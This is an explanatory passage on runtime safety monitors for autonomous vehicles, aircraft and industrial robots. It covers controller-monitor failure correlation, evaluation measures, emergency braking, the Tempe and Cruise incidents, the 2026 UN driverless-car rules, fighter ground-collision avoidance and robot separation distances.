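| Average | | 1.09% | 5.9% | 0.50% |

Multiplying the averages gives 1.09% × 5.9% = 0.064%, about an eighth of the true figure. The failures are independent during the day and during the night, but not overall, because darkness makes both more likely.

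Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, derive the missing term for any program with a checker. In the terms used here, it is

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the monitor is weak in the situations where the controller often fails, and negative if the monitor is strong there. Engineers usually don't know which is the case, so they can't use the simple product even as an upper or lower limit.

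Separate development does not make failures independent. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write their own version of the same missile-defence program without discussing it with each other. In 1984 they ran a million tests on each version. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the tests, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Four students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives the general explanation that some inputs are harder than others for every program.

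A controller and a learned monitor can fail together if they share training data, just as they can if they share a camera. If both train on images without wheelchair users, for example, both may overlook one. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* says that independence is difficult to demonstrate for learned components, and suggests using a conventional program as the monitor in some cases. This removes some common causes of failure, but the monitor's coverage can still change with the controller. That happened with Terrosi and colleagues' monitor, which had no learned part and used a different sensor from the controller.

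*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) proves that a safety layer can use the output of a learned component in the system it monitors without weakening the layer's guarantee, provided that component is independent of the one whose faults the layer guards against. For example, a program that guards against missed obstacles may use the output of a lane detector, because the car already needs a working lane detector to drive safely.

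### Evidence about rare events

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed dangers. The car in the first example would produce thousands of false alarms in 278 hours. But suppose a better car gets into danger once every 100,000 kilometres. Testers would need 300 dangerous situations to show that its monitor misses at most 1% of them, and collecting those would take 30 million kilometres of driving. They might have to start again after an update to the controller.

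Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence between very reliable programs either. Measuring how rarely two parts fail together takes about as many trials as testing the whole system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) instead uses a conservative form of Bayesian inference to combine road tests with evidence from design and verification.

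Records from everyday use also don't show what would have happened if a car had not braked after a warning. Simulation can show this, because engineers can run the same moment with and without the fallback. The comparison is valid only if a restarted simulation behaves exactly like the original. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues checked this with 3,000 replays, and all of them matched the original.

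Engineers can also cause failures by adding faults, such as artificial smoke or noise in the camera image. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but Popov and Strigini warn against treating the share of added faults a monitor catches as its coverage in real use. The estimate applies to real use if the added faults have the same mix as real ones. For example, a computer exposed to stronger radiation of the usual kind will probably fail in the usual ways, only more often. Nobody has a comparable reason to believe that added software faults resemble the unknown faults in a finished program, and the same problem applies to a neural network's mistakes. In principle, a monitor that catches 95% of added faults could catch any share of the real ones.

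### Common measures

To make evaluations comparable, Guerin and colleagues propose three measures. *Safety gain* is the improvement in safety due to the monitor. *Residual hazard* is the difference in safety between the monitored system and one with perfect perception. *Availability cost* is the loss in the system's ability to do its job. Engineers have to define scores for safety and for progress, so they must state what they count as harm.

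The choice of scores can change how effective a monitor appears. In one simulation, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the researchers disturbed the camera images in 12 different ways. The monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard as measured by recognition errors, at an availability cost of 6.5%. When the researchers counted accidents instead, it prevented only half of them, at an availability cost of 80%. The 80% figure is so high partly because the simulated car never resumed driving after an emergency stop.

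Other researchers have adopted this approach. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the three measures for a driving monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses common safety measures to compare monitors for an aircraft's runway detector. Some of these monitors check whether the operating conditions are permitted, some look for unfamiliar images, and others look for signs that the detector is failing.

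Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express everything as a cost, with one reset of the robot as the unit. If a warning makes the robot stop and start again, a monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate on successful runs is below

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × (saving per caught failure) / (cost per false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail and d is the share of failures caught. For the monitor that watched for a lack of movement, p was 0.137 and d was 0.879. Stopping a failing run early saved about 0.09 resets' worth of time, and a false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, so

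f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so using it was worse than letting every run finish. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would be worse than no monitor if it raised false alarms in more than about 3% of successful runs. The comparison covered five monitors in up to four test settings each, for a total of 15 combinations. Conventional measures of accuracy and timing gave the monitors 61 favourable verdicts out of 75, but none of the 15 combinations was clearly better than never intervening.

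This result depends on how much harm a failure does. Every failure in these simulations was a run that exceeded the time limit, so a warning could save only time. Suppose instead that each failure also destroyed an object worth five resets, unless the monitor caught it in time. Catching a failure would then save more, about 5.09 resets, but a false alarm would also lose more, about 2.04 resets, because the new attempt might fail and destroy the object. The same monitor could then raise false alarms in about 35% of successful runs before the losses outweighed the savings.

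## Use in road vehicles, aircraft and industrial robots

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar predictive monitor in road vehicles. A camera, a radar or both track the vehicle or pedestrian ahead, and a program predicts whether the car will hit it, usually by estimating the time to collision. If that time becomes too short, the system warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not react.

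### When an emergency brake should act

A car with speed v and deceleration a can avoid a stationary obstacle by braking only if it starts at least v / (2a) seconds before it would hit. The car can also swerve, and moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, braking must start earlier than swerving at speeds above about 14 metres per second (50 km/h).

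| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Impact speed if braking starts at the last moment to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 0.9 s | No impact |
| 70 km/h | 1.2 s | 0.9 s | 36 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.9 s | 70 km/h |

In town, an automatic braking system can stop the car in time even if it waits until the driver can no longer steer clear. On a fast road, waiting that long only makes the crash less severe. But if the system brakes earlier, 1.7 seconds before the expected collision, it will sometimes brake for a driver who was about to change lanes.

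This trade-off is part of a dispute over the American rule. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, required automatic emergency braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. A car must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and brake for pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. The tests also check for false braking, such as when a car drives over a steel plate or between two parked cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents car makers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It had argued that cars would have to brake much earlier than other drivers expect, which could cause rear-end collisions.

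Existing systems that warn drivers and brake automatically reduce rear-end crashes. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared American cars with and without these systems. Cars that warned the driver and then braked ran into the vehicle ahead about 50% less often. A warning alone reduced such crashes by 27%, so much of the benefit came from automatic braking. In 2025 a partnership of car makers and the US government reported that the reduction had grown from 46% for the 2015 to 2017 model years to 52% for 2021 to 2023.

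Results for pedestrians are weaker. Cicchino found in 2022 that braking systems that detect pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by about a quarter, but found no benefit on unlit roads at night. Darkness makes pedestrians harder to detect, but it does not make the prediction or the braking harder.

Figures on false braking are much less complete, because needless stops, unlike crashes, usually leave no police report or other record. NHTSA relies largely on complaints, which can reveal a defect but can't be used to calculate a rate per mile. In 2024 it widened an investigation of nearly three million Honda cars after drivers reported that the brakes had come on with nothing in the way. Some of those reports involved crashes.

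### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

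| Time before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s to 2.7 s | The classification changed several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | It classified her as a bicycle fully in its path, recognised the danger and started a one-second delay |
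| 0.2 s | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

The system had detected her early enough for the car to stop. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour (19 metres per second), so 2.6 seconds before impact it was some 50 metres away, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 26 metres. The system failed to predict her path because it discarded her earlier positions each time its classification of her changed, and so treated a person steadily crossing the road as an object that had just appeared. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

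Uber had added the one-second delay because the system gave too many false alarms. The delay gave the system time to confirm the danger and the operator time to take over. After it, the program could brake hard only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it alerted the operator and slowed the car gently. Full braking 1.2 seconds before impact would not have stopped the car in time, but on the same assumptions it would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 15 miles per hour.

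The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency brake while Uber's computer was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with that brake active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them, and the collision happened at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

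### What driverless operators publish

Waymo's published safety report describes a separate collision-avoidance system that can slow or stop the car if the main system misses an obstacle. The company also describes backup computing, steering, braking and power, and continuous checks for faults. If the car can't continue, it stops somewhere safe or pulls over. Waymo's crash statistics show far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause on comparable roads, but they cover the whole car, so they don't show how many crashes the separate system prevented or how often it braked unnecessarily.

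An incident in San Francisco shows how a fallback can go wrong. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a crash.

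In December 2025, a power cut switched off many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. This had worked when one car at a time needed help, but during the power cut so many cars sent requests at once that answers came late and stationary taxis blocked junctions.

### The UN rules of 2026

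A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two parallel texts because countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle standards.

UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

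The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has no direct effect on car makers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country must put it through its own rule-making process, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the text gives written reasons. The US regulator is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting comments until July 2027.

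Both texts set the goal that a driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on audits of the manufacturer, a documented safety argument and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A manufacturer therefore has to justify its own method of predicting unsafe behaviour.

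A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, monitor how its cars perform after sale and report problems to the authorities. Each car carries a recorder for safety-relevant data. Through these measures, a manufacturer or an authority might discover that cars of one type keep braking late. The measures work over weeks and months, so they do not protect the people in a car that is about to crash.

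Fleet monitoring needs signs of danger that are more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the working papers behind vehicle rules, describes a European Commission test of two such signs, using data from American drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Simple measures like these are good enough to compare fleets, but crashes are so rare that most alarms based on either measure alone would be false.

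A self-driving car has to deal with its own failures while it drives. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the requirement on "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". Under this explanation, the requirement covers anything that leaves the system unable to drive within its permitted conditions. This includes faults in the driving system itself, warnings from other parts of the car (such as low tyre pressure), and faults that trigger no warning but that a human driver would notice (such as a strange vibration).

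A self-driving car might be permitted to operate only on dry motorways in daylight. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes to clarify that a car leaving its permitted conditions must aim to stop in a safe place, in compliance with traffic rules. It can do so only if it detects that it is leaving those conditions. Fog that thickens over several minutes gives the car time to find a lay-by, but a sudden cloudburst may not.

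The stopped state is called a *mitigated risk condition*. A car may have to reach it after a collision, a fault, an exit from its permitted conditions, an external shutdown command or a failed handover to a person. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the rules distinguish systems with a *fallback user*, who must take over on request, from systems without one. If the fallback user does not respond, the car must stop by itself.

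The handover rules may still change. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want them to require a car to stop by itself if there is too little time for a safe handover. They also propose that a car should give up control gradually and take it back if the person is steering badly. To comply with the first proposal, a car would have to predict how long it can keep driving safely and compare this with the time a person needs to take over.

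Stopping in the wrong place remains a weak point. SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that the text does not define an unsafe location, so it does not require a report when a car reaches its stopped state in one. On this reading, a taxi that stops in a junction counts as having stopped successfully. In July the drafting group removed wording about the chosen stopping location from its guidance and agreed to revisit stops that contribute to a collision.

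No rules yet apply specifically to end-to-end driving models. Japan has asked the UN group to consider them because their decisions are hard to interpret, reproduce and trace after an accident. The group will start its next phase with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver amendments. China has gone ahead with a mandatory national standard. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, and that it requires a car to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre if a fallback user fails to take over.

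### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

A fighter pilot who blacks out in a hard turn, or loses track of which way is up, can fly a working aircraft into the ground. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped many of its F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. The system uses the jet's position, speed and attitude to continuously compute the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately. It compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights, and when the path comes too close to the terrain, it takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

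The timing depends on how the jet is flying. Suppose a jet dives at 250 metres per second and can pull up with a net acceleration of 39 metres per second squared, about four times gravity. Its path curves with a radius of

250² / 39 ≈ 1,600 metres

and in a dive at angle γ it loses 1,600 × (1 − cos γ) metres before it flies level. If it first has to roll upright for 1.5 seconds, it keeps sinking during that time as well.

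| Dive angle | Height lost while rolling | Height lost while pulling up | Total | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 190 m | 215 m | About 400 m | 5 s |
| 60° | 325 m | 800 m | About 1,125 m | 8 s |

A fixed warning height would be far too cautious for some dives and fatally low for others. Acting at the last moment keeps false alarms rare, because a conscious pilot would normally have pulled up earlier. The developers' first aim was to do no harm, followed by keeping out of the pilot's way and then preventing collisions. Pilots would soon have switched off a system that interrupted low-level flying.

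By 2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven aircraft, and later counts are higher. These are individual cases, not a percentage reduction, but each is unusually convincing because a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would have crashed without the pull-up. It is less certain that a car that braked a second before a possible collision would otherwise have crashed.

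Because of its design, the system cannot avoid a mast that is missing from its map or pull up a jet that is already too slow to manoeuvre.

### A neural network on a runway

Civil aviation has no comparable record for learned components, but it has a standard design for monitoring them. The standards body ASTM International published its practice for runtime assurance of unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The design is similar to Simplex, and engineers write its monitor as conventional software and certify it separately.

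*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA, 2024) extends this design. It studies an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, and a simple controller then steers. All the tests took place in the flight simulator X-Plane.

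Before operation, an analysis program searched for the conditions under which the aircraft strays too far. Each simulated run lasts about three minutes, so the program could not try every condition. After each run, it updated a statistical model and chose the next starting point that would improve the model most, usually near the boundary between success and failure. The researchers turned the resulting map of safe and unsafe conditions into rules for the monitor.

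| What the monitor checks | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Starting position | The aircraft must start inside a region from which simulated runs stayed within 40 feet of the centreline |
| Motion | It must not be near the right edge and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds |
| Network output | The estimates must neither freeze nor jump about |
| Steering | The aircraft must not weave or vibrate |
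| Camera | The image must not be too dark, too bright, blurred or blocked for long |
| Time of day | The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30 |

Most of these rules detect trouble that is already happening. The starting-position rule instead predicts the whole run from its first moment, which is possible only because the taxi run is nearly the same every time.

The rule on the time of day was added because the system effectively stopped working in the afternoon, when the aircraft cast its shadow on the runway in front of the camera. Few engineers would have expected this failure. The network had trained only on images taken at 9 in the morning. It did less well earlier, when the images were darker, and better around noon. A clock is a crude monitor, since a cloudy afternoon has no shadow, but it is easy to verify. The rule also permits use until 14:30, although the success rate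 begins to fall at 14:00.

The monitor has more choices than an ordinary switch because the aircraft carries two networks for the same task. One is better overall, but dirt on certain parts of the lens disables it. The other is less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when dirt appears on those parts. If neither network is suitable, the trusted fallback takes over. Another rule limits how often control may change.

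He and Schumann overstate the result when they describe it as an assurance that the chosen network performs safely. The monitor can reliably check that the aircraft is in a region where the network did well in simulation, but the network may still fail there on a real runway. To avoid too many false alarms, they also let the monitor ignore brief violations, but they don't report how many false alarms remained or how many failures the monitor missed. This matters because an aircraft travelling at 5 metres per second and 10 degrees off course drifts almost 9 metres sideways in the 10 seconds the rule allows.

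The research follows guidance that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2021 for learned components that assist a human. The established standard for flight software, DO-178C, covers only conventional programs. In the guidance, EASA asks a company to define the conditions in which its component will operate, show that the training data covers them and quantify how well the component generalises. If this evidence leaves a gap, the company has to add a safeguard, such as a monitor. EASA extended the guidance in 2024 to systems in which people and machines share tasks, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications as a step towards binding rules.

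### Robots that slow down near people

A factory robot used to work behind a fence. *Speed-and-separation monitoring* lets people approach a moving robot, provided that it always stops before anyone can reach it. Laser scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops if that distance falls below the *protective separation distance*:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

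S_h is how far the person could walk, usually at an assumed 1.6 metres per second, before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the last three terms add up to 0.27 metres.

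| Robot | Speed towards the person | Braking time | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light arm | 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.16 m |
| The same arm, slowed down | 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.76 m |
| Heavy arm | 2 m/s | 1 s | 3.2 m |

For the light arm at full speed, the person could walk 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres, while the arm moves 0.1 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Slowing the arm shortens the distance needed between them, so a robot can keep working at half speed as someone approaches and stop only if they come closer still.

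The formula assumes the worst case over the next second or so, so the robot often slows down needlessly, but a stopped arm is much less serious than a crushed hand. The formula can be used without knowing how the software plans the robot's movements, so it also works for a learned policy, as long as a separate system measures the distance between the robot and the person and applies the brakes. It does not cover a person who runs, or a part that flies out of the gripper.

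The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. The International Organization for Standardization included the specification's requirements in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for its installation.

Accident records provide little evidence of how well the method works. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, identified 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, many from a time when fences were the normal protection. Without data on how many hours people spent near each kind of robot, nobody can calculate a reduction in risk from such counts.

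### How the fields compare

| Use | Horizon | Response | Evidence from the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 1 to 2 s | Brake | About half as many rear-end crashes |
| Ground-collision avoidance | About 5 to 10 s | Roll upright and pull up | Eight pilots saved by 2019 |
| Speed-and-separation monitoring | Up to about 1 s | Slow down or stop | Accident counts without a comparison |
| Driverless taxis | Seconds or longer | Brake, pull over or ask for help | Few injuries overall, but the monitor's share is unknown |
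| Centreline tracking | Seconds to minutes | Change network or use the fallback | Simulation only |

The evidence partly supports the view that prediction works best when the hazard is physical, the prediction covers a short time and the fallback is simple. The two systems with a proven benefit fit this description. Factory robots fit it just as well, but the evidence for their benefit comes from engineering arguments instead of accident data. Physical hazards are also the easiest to count, so some of the difference between the fields may come from how hazards are measured.

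These three conditions are not sufficient either. Emergency braking for pedestrians meets all of them but still showed no benefit on unlit roads, because the sensors failed to detect pedestrians and the system had nothing to base a forecast on. The Cruise taxi had a simple fallback but used it in a type of collision for which it was unsuitable.

The best evidence for monitors also comes from systems that correct human errors. Emergency braking corrects a driver who looked away, and ground-collision avoidance corrects a pilot who blacked out. The designers of both could learn from decades of human accidents, and the errors these systems correct change little from year to year. A learned controller makes different mistakes, and these can change with every update. He and Schumann describe runtime assurance in cars as still in its infancy. No operator has published figures on how often a monitor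 caught a learned controller's mistake in time.
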